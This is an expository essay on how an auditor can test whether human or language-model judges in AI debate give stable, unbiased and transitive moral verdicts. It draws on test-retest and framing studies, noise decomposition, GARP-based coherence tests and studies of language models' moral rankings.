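In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious.

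The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, often only slightly. But 14% of the judgments crossed the midpoint, so the same person thought the character should act in one week and should not in the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so most were not small shifts around the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to supply organs for five, to 20% for the case of the leaking gas. More than half of the participants reversed at least once.

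The test-retest correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas is unremarkable, even though the dilemmas are hard by design, since correlations for other moral questionnaires range from 0.44 to 0.82. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, had expected people to be less stable on dilemmas than on general moral statements, but found them about equally stable. Growing confidence doesn't explain the changes, because it would have made ratings that stayed on one side of the scale more extreme, and only 45% of the changes in those ratings went that way. A few fickle people weren't responsible either, since most of those who reversed their judgments did so on only one or two dilemmas.

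For an auditor, the most important possible explanation for the reversals is that participants had thought of new reasons. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. About 16% reported that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, but they produced only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, slightly more than their share. Scores for open-mindedness and reflectiveness did little to predict reversals. Judgments that had already reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again, compared with those that had not, whereas one would expect a reasoned change to last.

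That last result is weaker evidence against reasoned changes than it seems. Suppose a judge has no settled view and rules for mercy with probability p at each hearing. The chance that her first two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p). The chance that they differ and she then returns to her original verdict is p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p, which simplifies to p(1 − p). So half of all reversed verdicts should reverse again at a third hearing, whatever p is. If every change were permanent, none would reverse again. Since 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third rounds, the fivefold odds imply that very roughly a third of the previously reversed ones reversed again. Some of the changes therefore probably lasted, although a lasting change need not be a reasoned one. An auditor who can run three hearings can count the repeat reversals directly.

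### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

AI developers who want a system to follow people's moral views often survey those people once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether one survey is enough. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards, and weight. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. Of 82 people recruited, 52 gave enough answers to analyse.

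On three pairs with an obvious answer, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they made it 86 to 88% of the time. This measure overstates consistency because it can't fall below 50%. Given how much participants varied, two answers picked at random from the same person on a controversial pair would differ about 20% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair.

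Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used those weights to score the two patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, choices were less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). The earlier model of judges would predict less stability in close choices, because a small disturbance can change the sign of m − h when it is close to zero. An auditor should therefore ask judges how close each decision was, and treat reversals on near ties more leniently.

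Another of their results is weaker evidence than the repeated pairs. They trained models to predict participants' choices, then compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Models trained on two single sessions from the same person agreed 79.6% of the time. Models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed 73.4% of the time. This makes people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the single-session models were bound to be less accurate because they had less data. Even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule agreed with itself only 88.6% of the time by this measure.

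No participant in either project read a debate, and their answers had no consequences. Hearing both sides at length might make judges more consistent, or it might expose them to more that could sway them.

### Changing the wording or the order

People may judge a policy differently if they read that it will save 200 of 600 people than if they read that 400 will die, which psychologists call a framing effect. Most framing studies show each version to a different group. In a meta-analysis of moral framing studies, McDonald (2021) found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations with this design, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of 0.22 would move an evenly divided panel to roughly 59% against 41%.

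As with matched cases, that 9-point shift is only the minimum share of judges affected, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that studies of separate groups can't establish the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

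Researchers disagree about how much framing matters. The philosopher Joshua May argues that it has small effects on a minority of moral judgments. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reject his estimates and add that even effects of that size would be a problem. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can be a problem even when it changes only the strength of a judgment. Such changes matter if developers reward debaters according to the judge's confidence.

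Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that professional philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order effects as other people, even when they reported expertise on the issues in question. Making them pause and think before answering did not reduce these effects.

A judge who is tested twice may guess the purpose of the test or simply repeat the first answer. *It's not right but it's permitted* raises both objections to an earlier study of wording. Waiting several weeks between tests reduces both risks, but judges will also reverse some verdicts in that time for unrelated reasons, so the auditor needs a comparison group. Suppose 200 judges hear the doctor debate twice. Half hear it in the same order both times, and 14% of them reverse their verdicts. The other half hear it with the order switched the second time, and 26% reverse. The auditor can attribute only the difference to the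 switch, which is 12 percentage points, give or take 11, rather than the full 26%.

The new wording must also ask the same question. A judge can consistently hold that the doctor's lie is permitted but not right, so "permitted" and "right" are not interchangeable. The form of the answer should stay the same too, because *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can reverse completely when the response task changes.

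Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, distinguish the order of information within a case from the order of the cases themselves. In a debate, an auditor can't just swap the speeches, because a rebuttal would then come before the argument it answers. The debaters can write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and the auditor can swap those. The order of whole debates is easier to control. A judge who has just read about a cruel deception may be harder on the doctor, so each judge should get the debates in a random order. (Language models can also reverse moral rankings when the order of the options changes, as the next section describes.)

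### Which differences between judges are errors

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the disagreement among judges into parts. Noise is their term for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. They point out that anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer, just as someone looking at the back of a shooting target can see how widely the holes scatter without seeing the bullseye. Their decomposition is

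system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance. Level noise is the variation in judges' overall averages, as when one judge is more lenient than another. Stable pattern noise arises when a judge is consistently more lenient or severe on particular cases than their average would predict. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times.

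Suppose Ines, Lena and a third judge, Omar, rate their support for the mercy side from 0 to 100. They judge the doctor debate and a debate about whether a nurse may tell a child that a painful injection won't hurt. A month later they judge both again.

| Judge | Doctor, first | Doctor, second | Nurse, first | Nurse, second | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30 | 40 | 62 | 52 | 46 |
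| Lena | 65 | 45 | 72 | 82 | 66 |
| Omar | 55 | 65 | 42 | 62 | 56 |

The panel's overall average is 56. Ines is 10 below it, Lena is 10 above and Omar matches it, so the level variance is (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or 66.7.

To measure the stable pattern, the auditor compares each judge's average on a debate with the average expected from the judge's level. The panel averages 50 on the doctor debate and 62 on the nurse debate, and Omar's expected averages are the same. He actually averages 60 on the doctor debate and 52 on the nurse debate, 10 above and 10 below what was expected. Ines and Lena are each 5 below their expected averages on the doctor debate and 5 above on the nurse debate. The mean of the six squared differences is 50.

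Finally, each rating is 5 or 10 points from the judge's own average for that debate, and the mean square of these gaps is also 50. The total variance is 166.7, a standard deviation of about 13 points. Level accounts for 40% of it, and stable pattern and occasion for 30% each.

These figures describe the twelve ratings exactly, but they understate occasion noise beyond them, because each rating makes up half of the two-hearing average it is compared with. A better estimate of the occasion variance is half the mean squared difference between hearings, which here is 100 instead of 50. Some of the apparent level and pattern differences are therefore occasion noise. With real data, an auditor should use many more debates and a statistical model that separates the components.

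Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat all three parts as faults. That is reasonable for criminal sentences, since a prison term shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. In moral debates, though, the level difference between Ines and Lena may come from weighting values differently. Lena may also just use higher numbers for the same opinion, a problem that judges avoid by giving a verdict for one side or the other. Omar's pattern may be principled too. He might think that a child who catches a nurse lying will fear hospitals for years, while the dying patient won't live that long.

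Occasion noise can't be defended this way. Lena's two answers, 65 and 45, put her on opposite sides of the doctor debate. An auditor can treat this part of the disagreement as error without taking a moral position, unless the judge found the debate nearly tied or had a reason for changing her answer.

The stable pattern in a judge's repeated answers can mix legitimate values, such as Omar's concern for children, with bias, such as Tom's habit of siding with his party. Repetition can't separate the two, so the auditor has to return to matched cases and source swaps.

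Even if Ines and Lena both have legitimate values, an AI system's reward shouldn't depend on which of them was available. This problem comes from how the institution assigns judges, so the remedy is a larger panel, not a correction to Lena. Averaging the ratings of four judges cuts all three variances to a quarter if the judges are independent. Asking one judge four times cuts only the occasion variance and leaves the effect of her values unchanged. Both methods need care if the wording moves the whole panel, and the section on failed verdicts returns to estimating a panel's values in that case.

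### When a judge ought to change

Developers use debate partly because arguments can improve a judge's opinion. If Lena favours mercy before the debate and honesty after it, the debate may have improved hers. An auditor should therefore compare the verdicts she gives after separate hearings, and never count a change from her pre-debate opinion as instability.

When a judge answers the same question differently the second time, the change is sometimes an improvement. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases, then judged them again. In the first round, 62% of the answers to a pair were inconsistent. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% when people saw the cases separately again, and by 38% when they saw each pair side by side. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent brought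 the reduction to 48%, though the extra gain could be due to chance. An auditor who counted every correction as a failure would therefore penalise judges for improving. However, 30% of the inconsistencies stayed the same and 7% got worse.

The simplest control is for the auditor to show the judge both verdicts after the second one and ask what changed. A good answer identifies something in the case or the arguments that bears on the verdict, such as a concession the judge overlooked. Since judges can invent reasons, someone else should assess the answer. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments that people are more likely to notice inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own.

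A stricter control tests whether the judge's reason transfers to related cases. Suppose Lena switches from favouring mercy to favouring honesty, and explains that a dying patient needs the truth to settle his affairs. The auditor then gives her one debate in which the patient has an estranged son he might still call, and another in which he has already said his goodbyes and signed his will. If her explanation is right, she should favour honesty more strongly in the first. Judges who did not change their minds should hear the same two debates, because most people might see a difference between them. If Lena distinguishes the two cases no more than those judges do, the test does not support her explanation, though she may still have had a reason that she expressed badly.

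The auditor also has to avoid changing a judge's answer simply by repeating the debate. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) reports an experiment with 607 Americans in which repetition made wrongdoing seem less wrong. Judges might therefore be easier on the doctor at a second hearing just because the lie has become familiar. To check, the auditor can give the debate to a new group of judges at the same time as the second hearing. If the repeat judges are more lenient than the new ones, familiarity is a likely cause.

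Judges should not learn between hearings how others ruled, either. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) reports experiments in which corrective feedback shifted people's moral preferences towards newly learned rules. A judge who adopts the auditor's preferences this way may rule very consistently, but the verdicts will no longer express the judge's own values.

### Why a biased judge can look stable

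A judge who keeps reversing their verdict is unreliable, but the reversals don't reveal a motive. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that mood, tiredness or social pressure might cause some of them, but they did not test this. Some popular explanations now look wrong. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, sitting at a dirty desk does not alter people's moral judgments, though it was once thought to.

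Stable verdicts don't prove that a judge is fair, either. Tom's party is the same from week to week, so his loyalty may produce the same verdict every time, and it can even make him more consistent than he would be without it. In the earlier model, Tom's total is +2 with his party bonus and −1 without it. If each hearing adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2, Tom with the bonus rules for mercy 84% of the time, and two of his verdicts disagree 27% of the time. Without the bonus, he rules for mercy 31% of the time, and two verdicts disagree 43% of the time, because his values alone leave him closer to a tie. An institution that kept only its most stable judges would therefore be more likely to keep Tom if he was biased.

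## Testing whether a judge's trade-offs fit together

A judge can give the same verdict every time she hears a particular debate and still contradict herself across debates. Suppose the doctor can tell the dying patient the truth, change the subject or lie, and an auditor runs a debate on each pair of options. The judge rules that telling the truth is better than changing the subject, changing the subject is better than lying, and lying is better than telling the truth. Each verdict is defensible on its own, but no ranking of the options is consistent with all three.

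The auditor can see this without knowing what the doctor should do. There are six ways to rank three options, and a judge who follows any one of them passes. Ines and Lena can both pass even if Ines puts the truth first and Lena puts the lie first. Coherence tests therefore allow judges to weight values differently.

Circular verdicts also make a poor training signal. If arguing for the truth beats arguing for evasion, arguing for the lie beats arguing for the truth, and arguing for evasion beats arguing for the lie, then whichever position a debater learns to argue, another would earn a higher reward, and training may never settle.

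### Circular verdicts and ordinary slips

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. The judge in the example breaks this rule, but one circle is weak evidence against her because a single careless verdict can create it.

Suppose a judge ranks the truth above evasion and evasion above the lie, but has a chance e of ruling the wrong way in any debate. Her verdicts form a circle if she errs only in the debate between the truth and the lie, which has probability e(1 − e)², or only in the other two debates, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a circle is e(1 − e). If she heard one debate twice, the probability of two different verdicts would be 2e(1 − e), twice as high.

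An auditor can therefore estimate the share of triples that slips alone would make circular by halving the judge's reversal rate on repeat hearings. This assumes that slips are independent and equally likely in every debate. People reversed 14% of their judgments in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, and for a judge with that reversal rate, slips would make about 7% of triples circular. If 20% of the judge's triples were circular, slips alone would not explain it.

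Three options are also too few for a pass to be convincing, because choices made by coin toss would fit some ranking 75% of the time. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n! possible rankings, so the chance of passing by coin toss is n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Options | Pairs to judge | Chance that random verdicts are transitive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
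| 7 | 21 | 0.24% |

Human moral choices seem to be orderly but noisy. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues compared the choices of 28 people with models of how someone with transitive preferences might choose inconsistently. In the weak utility model, a person has one fixed ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. This model fitted everyone's choices, but a version that allowed very few mistakes fitted badly. In the random utility model, a person has several transitive rankings and uses different ones at different times. This model also fitted everyone's choices, and a statistical comparison favoured it.

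Earlier evidence of circular preferences may also be weaker than it looked. Regenwetter and Dana found that the data from many studies meant to elicit such preferences are consistent with transitive ones. A sample of 28 people can't rule out a minority with circular preferences. Still, an auditor can reasonably expect most human judges to pass a test that allows for noise, though nearly all would fail one that required near-perfect consistency.

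The auditor should test each judge separately, because a panel's majority preferences can be circular even when no member's are. Suppose Ines ranks the truth first, then evasion, then the lie. Lena thinks evasion leaves the patient guessing, so she ranks it last, with the lie first and the truth second. Omar ranks evasion first, then the lie, then the truth. By two votes to one, the panel prefers the truth to evasion, evasion to the lie, and the lie to the truth. The same pattern can appear in a single judge who wavers between these three rankings, so the random utility model needs its own test.

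### Choosing between bundles

A verdict between two options shows which one the judge ranks higher, but not how much of one good the judge would give up to get more of another. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies to choices between bundles, which combine different amounts of two or more goods.

Imagine that a country can end a war sooner, and save soldiers on both sides, by bombing civilians. Let c be the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. In scenario 1, the possible combinations satisfy s = 8 − 2c, so each civilian spared means two fewer soldiers saved. In scenario 2, they satisfy s = 6 − c, so each civilian spared means one fewer soldier saved. Suppose a judge chooses (c, s) = (3, 2) in scenario 1 and (1, 5) in scenario 2.

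| Scenario | Choice | Bundle the judge turned down | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: s = 8 − 2c | (3, 2) | (1, 6), which is better than (1, 5) | (3, 2) is better than (1, 5) |
| 2: s = 6 − c | (1, 5) | (3, 3), which is better than (3, 2) | (1, 5) is better than (3, 2) |

In each scenario, the judge could have saved as many civilians and soldiers as they chose to save in the other, plus a million more soldiers. If the judge agrees that more survivors of either kind is better, no weighting of civilians against soldiers can justify both choices.

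Suppose the judge chooses (1, 6) in scenario 1 and (4, 2) in scenario 2. These choices are consistent, although they look more erratic. In scenario 1, sparing four million civilians would have saved no soldiers, so (4, 2) was unavailable. In scenario 2, sparing one million civilians would have saved only five million soldiers, so (1, 6) was unavailable. The judge never rejected either bundle in favor of the other, and spared more civilians when sparing each one meant losing fewer soldiers.

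Choosing x when y was available shows that the judge considers x at least as good as y. If y was strictly within the limits on what the judge could choose, rather than right at them, the choice shows that the judge considers x better. A set of choices violates GARP if it shows that x is at least as good as y, either directly or through a chain of comparisons with other bundles, while another choice shows that y is better than x.

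Economists rely on this condition because Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some stable measure of value in which more is better (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If a judge's choices pass, no other test of those choices could show that no single ranking fits them all.

Violations also differ in size. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far an auditor has to shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. In scenario 1 the budget is 2c + s = 8, and (1, 5) uses 7 of it, or 87.5%. In scenario 2 the budget is c + s = 6, and (3, 2) uses 5 of it, or 83%. If the auditor counts a bundle as available only when it uses less than 87.5% of the budget, (1, 5) is no longer available in scenario 1. The choice there then reveals no preference over (1, 5), and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.875, where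 1 means full consistency.

Two scenarios are still a weak test. Of the 35 ways to choose one whole-number bundle from each, only 8 violate GARP, so a judge who picked at random would usually pass.

### A war dilemma with 1,745 judges

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller version of this dilemma to 1,745 American adults. Each participant judged 21 scenarios, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for every civilian killed. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers by force. Participants also judged a second version of the same scenarios, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

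In the baseline version, 71% of participants never violated GARP, compared with 77% when the civilians had supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. A participant could make up to 152 violations, and simulated people who answered at random made a median of 61. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the cost of saving lives as the sample did on average, but had no stable ranking. These simulated people made a median of 45 violations, so sensitivity to costs doesn't explain the participants' consistency.

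The number of violations is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Guzmán and colleagues took participants who were consistent in the baseline version and changed one of each person's answers at random. After the change, 39% still had no violations, but about one in twenty had 23 or more. An auditor who finds 23 violations should therefore check whether a single odd choice explains them before concluding that the judge made many mistakes.

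To estimate how much the lives of civilians and soldiers counted, Guzmán and colleagues fitted this formula to the average answers:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here v is how right a bundle seems, α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how readily people shift towards whichever group can be saved with fewer losses in the other. If sparing one more civilian means sparing p fewer soldiers, the best bundle has c/s = [α/(1 − α)]p^(−σ). When p is 1, α is the civilians' share of the survivors. The consistent choices in the worked example, (1, 6) and (4, 2), fit the formula with α = 0.67 and σ = 3.6.

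| Version | α | Soldiers that one more civilian is worth, if equal numbers survive |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.1 |

The last column follows from the formula and the fitted values of σ, which were all close to 2. A weight of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean people valued a civilian four times as much as a soldier.

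The weights changed because participants thought it mattered whether people had chosen to take part in the war. That reason is arguably legitimate, and 69% of participants never moved in the opposite direction, for example by sparing more civilians when they had supported the war. But 78% of participants changed some judgments between versions, and 49% of those had no violations in either version. A judge with a double standard could also have no violations within each version. If an auditor replaced willingness with the civilians' political party, a biased judge might have one coherent set of weights for Red civilians and another for Blue ones. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the weights across matched cases.

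### What the exchange with Greene leaves open

The war study led to a dispute about how people reach such judgments. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes moral dilemmas to a conflict between an emotional alarm about harming people and deliberate reasoning about good and bad outcomes. Guzmán and colleagues took earlier work by Greene and Fiery Cushman to imply that people can't weigh this alarm against other considerations. On that reading, participants should have spared either every civilian or none, yet 71% chose a compromise at least once.

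Greene replied in a 2023 letter that his theory does not rule out compromises. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and cited a version in which the mind integrates emotional and utilitarian assessments. Cosmides and colleagues answer that this misses their main finding, that the compromises satisfied GARP. They also say that the version he cited includes no process for finding the best compromise. In a separate commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

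Cosmides and colleagues are right that compromises alone don't settle the matter. But the original study's conclusion that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP seems too strong. Someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers would maximise the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved in every scenario, and would therefore satisfy GARP, apart from any effects of rounding. Participants saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, so they can't all have followed this rule, though some may have.

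An auditor doesn't have to decide which theory of the mind is correct, but shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the judge weighed anything, because a bored judge who splits every difference will also pass.

### Language models

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted GARP to survey answers. In October 2024, 39 models rated five moral statements from 0 to 5. One statement, that it is acceptable to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm, is close to the doctor debate. After one unrestricted round, each model completed 160 rounds in which it had to choose from a list of 100 sets of answers. With these lists, a model could move one answer in a given direction only by compromising on others.

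Each list was selected at random and might not include a consistent model's preferred answers. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models did better than 95% of the random sets, compared with about two expected by chance. This is evidence of some structure in the models' choices, but the other 32 were not clearly better than chance. Several models chose the first option every time. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

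In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity in five later models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse one. The descriptions covered violations of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, which makes 21 pairs of principles. They presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read each model's probability for either answer directly instead of asking the same question many times.

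In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single order, which random answers would do in about 1 set in 400. But the model followed its order with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, and only 13 sets fitted a mixture of several transitive orders. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single order in 10 of its 12 sets.

The order in which the descriptions were presented had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model at each level of severity, and in 26 of the 30 comparisons either the ranking or the pattern of violations changed. Grok, for example, ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven under one order and the second least bad under the other. No set of moral values explains that change. A coherent ranking under one order is therefore not enough to show that a model has stable values.

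Averaging hid most of this disorder. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models had transitive rankings. These were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An average can look orderly if the effects of position cancel out and leave a small but steady difference between the descriptions. An auditor should therefore test each set of verdicts separately before deciding whether to average them.

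Human raters had scored the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty at every level, so the models may have been ranking severity as well as principles. This doesn't affect the transitivity results, since a transitive judge could rank the descriptions on any basis.

Wasson and colleagues tested all five models with reasoning switched off, and a judge that reasons before its verdict may do better. Andrews cites experiments by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied better with the axioms of rational choice. He also cites Wen, who found that models complied substantially less with GARP when given a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert. An auditor should therefore test the model with the same instructions and reasoning settings it will use as a judge.

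### Estimating a judge's weights

A judge who passes GARP has some stable ranking, but the test doesn't identify it. An auditor can estimate the weights behind a judge's verdicts by fitting a judgment policy model, an equation that predicts verdicts from the features of each case.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond developed this approach from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people infer a fact from cues, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. One equation relates the cues to the fact, and a second relates them to the person's judgment. Moral debates have no answer key, so the auditor can't estimate the first equation, but can estimate the second from the judge's verdicts and the cases alone. Clearer Thinking used a similar method in the United States, fitting a separate linear regression to each participant's ratings of moral scenarios to estimate how much that person cared about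 each of 15 moral dimensions.

For a series of debates like the doctor's, the equation could be

logit P(mercy) = k + w₁D − w₂T + bL

D is the distress the truth would cause and T is the damage a lie would do to other patients' trust, both on a scale from 0 to 10. L is +1 if the mercy side has the judge's party label, −1 if the honesty side has it, and 0 if neither does. The constant k measures any general leaning. Suppose the auditor fits the equation to three judges and finds k close to zero for each.

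| Judge | w₁ (distress) | w₂ (trust) | b (own party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Omar | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tom | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Lena and Omar have the same value weighting, because both count a point of distress twice as heavily as a point of trust. Omar's numbers are larger because his verdicts are more predictable. If distress is 5 and the damage to trust is 8, Lena rules for mercy 69% of the time and Omar 83%. In this kind of model, only the ratios between weights reflect values. Tom's party label has the same effect as 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 points of distress, which estimates the bonus that earlier examples assumed.

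The features have to vary independently. If the lies that would spare the most distress would always do the most damage to trust, the auditor can't separate the two weights. The auditor should assign party labels at random, since otherwise b might reflect a difference in the arguments. The auditor also needs many verdicts. A common rule of thumb is at least ten verdicts on the less frequent side for each estimated number, which here means at least 40 on that side. A human judge would need weeks to supply those, though a language model can do it in minutes.

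*Moral preference reversals* found that a person's judgments can reverse from one response task to another, so it is best to fit the equation to the judge's actual verdicts rather than to ratings the judge gives elsewhere.

### Reading the verdicts that the weights don't explain

Suppose the fitted weights predict 78% of a judge's verdicts. The other 22% could come from slips, from bias, or from legitimate considerations that the equation leaves out. The auditor can estimate how much could come from slips by having the judge hear the same debates again. If she reverses 14% of her verdicts, even a complete account of her settled views would predict only 86 to 92% of them. The figure is 86% if all the wavering is in near ties and 92% if it is spread evenly across debates. That leaves 8 to 14 percentage points for the auditor to investigate as possible bias or omitted considerations.

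A study of court judges suggests what such an investigation might find. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between setting cash bail and releasing the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues found all the small decision trees that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant.

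For about 18% of the decisions, none of the magistrate's trees predicted the outcome correctly. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for 100 of these and traced them all to flaws in the data. Some forms had the wrong box ticked. In other cases the magistrate knew something the database didn't include, such as charges in another county or details heard at the hearing. For example, one magistrate released one man accused of family assault but not another because the second assault was much more violent. The database recorded both charges the same way.

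An auditor who treated unexplained decisions as errors would therefore have blamed magistrates for using information missing from the database. But the written reasons don't rule out bias, since a magistrate who disliked a defendant could also cite the violence of the offence. To test whether violence explains the difference, the auditor would have to add it to the data and see whether the magistrate treats it the same way in other cases.

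Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplained decisions and then found that a small decision tree could describe at least 85% of the rest for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing the unexplained decisions first makes the fit look better than it was. For one magistrate, the best tree was 66% accurate on all the decisions and about 92% accurate without the unexplained ones. Occasional prejudice would also be hard to predict, so removing these decisions might remove some of the evidence for it.

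The magistrates were fairly consistent with themselves but much less so with each other. Given two similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important predictors of their decisions. This doesn't prove that race influenced them, because race can be a proxy for facts missing from the data, but it is a reason to test those magistrates with matched cases.

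### Judges who pass too easily

A judge who follows an absolute rule can't fail a coherence test. In the war study, 367 participants chose the same extreme in every scenario of both versions, and no set of scenarios could have revealed a contradiction in their answers. A judge who never permits a doctor to lie will also pass. That judge may sincerely believe in a duty of honesty, or may be using the rule to avoid reading the debates.

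The auditor can learn more about such a judge by raising the stakes until most people with that rule would hesitate. For example, the truth might cause the patient to refuse the only drug that relieves his pain. If the judge still forbids the lie, the auditor has learned how far the rule extends, but not whether it is right. GARP also assumes that the judge wants more of both goods, but someone who sees honesty as a duty may not think of it as a quantity to trade.

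Prejudice can be coherent. Viktor, who thinks doctors owe the truth to men but not to women, would pass every test in this section. So would a judge who ranked options only by which party supports them, as long as the parties' positions didn't change.

Easy tests can also produce high scores. Andrews describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in four areas, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. An auditor who reports that a judge passed a test should also report how often random choices would pass it.

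### Whether values have to be transitive

Some philosophers deny that circular preferences are always a mistake. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin argues that "better than, all things considered" may not be transitive. One of his arguments uses a series of pains that starts with two years of torture and ends with an extra mosquito bite every month of an immensely long life. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts several times as long, and each seems preferable to the next. If preferences must be transitive, the torture is preferable to the mosquito bites, which hardly anyone believes.

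Temkin thinks that what matters in a comparison can depend on the options being compared. For example, duration decides between two pains of similar intensity, but not between torture and mosquito bites. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* quotes Butler and Pogrebna's view that transitivity must hold if each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Temkin rejects the assumption that each option has such a value.

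The judge with circular verdicts about the doctor could defend herself similarly. She might say that telling the truth is better than evading because it is more candid, that evading is better than lying because it avoids active deception, and that lying is better than telling the truth because it spares the patient distress.

The blog essay *Intransitivity Is Invisible* replies that even if moral truth contains circles, our moral intuitions are too unreliable to detect them, so any particular circle is best explained as an error. This is persuasive for a circle that appears once, but less so for one that recurs at most hearings, since ordinary slips would produce it only about 7% of the time at the reversal rate used earlier. Temkin's example is also hard to dismiss as a slip because so many people share the intuitions behind it, although they may all be bad at imagining very long periods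 of time.

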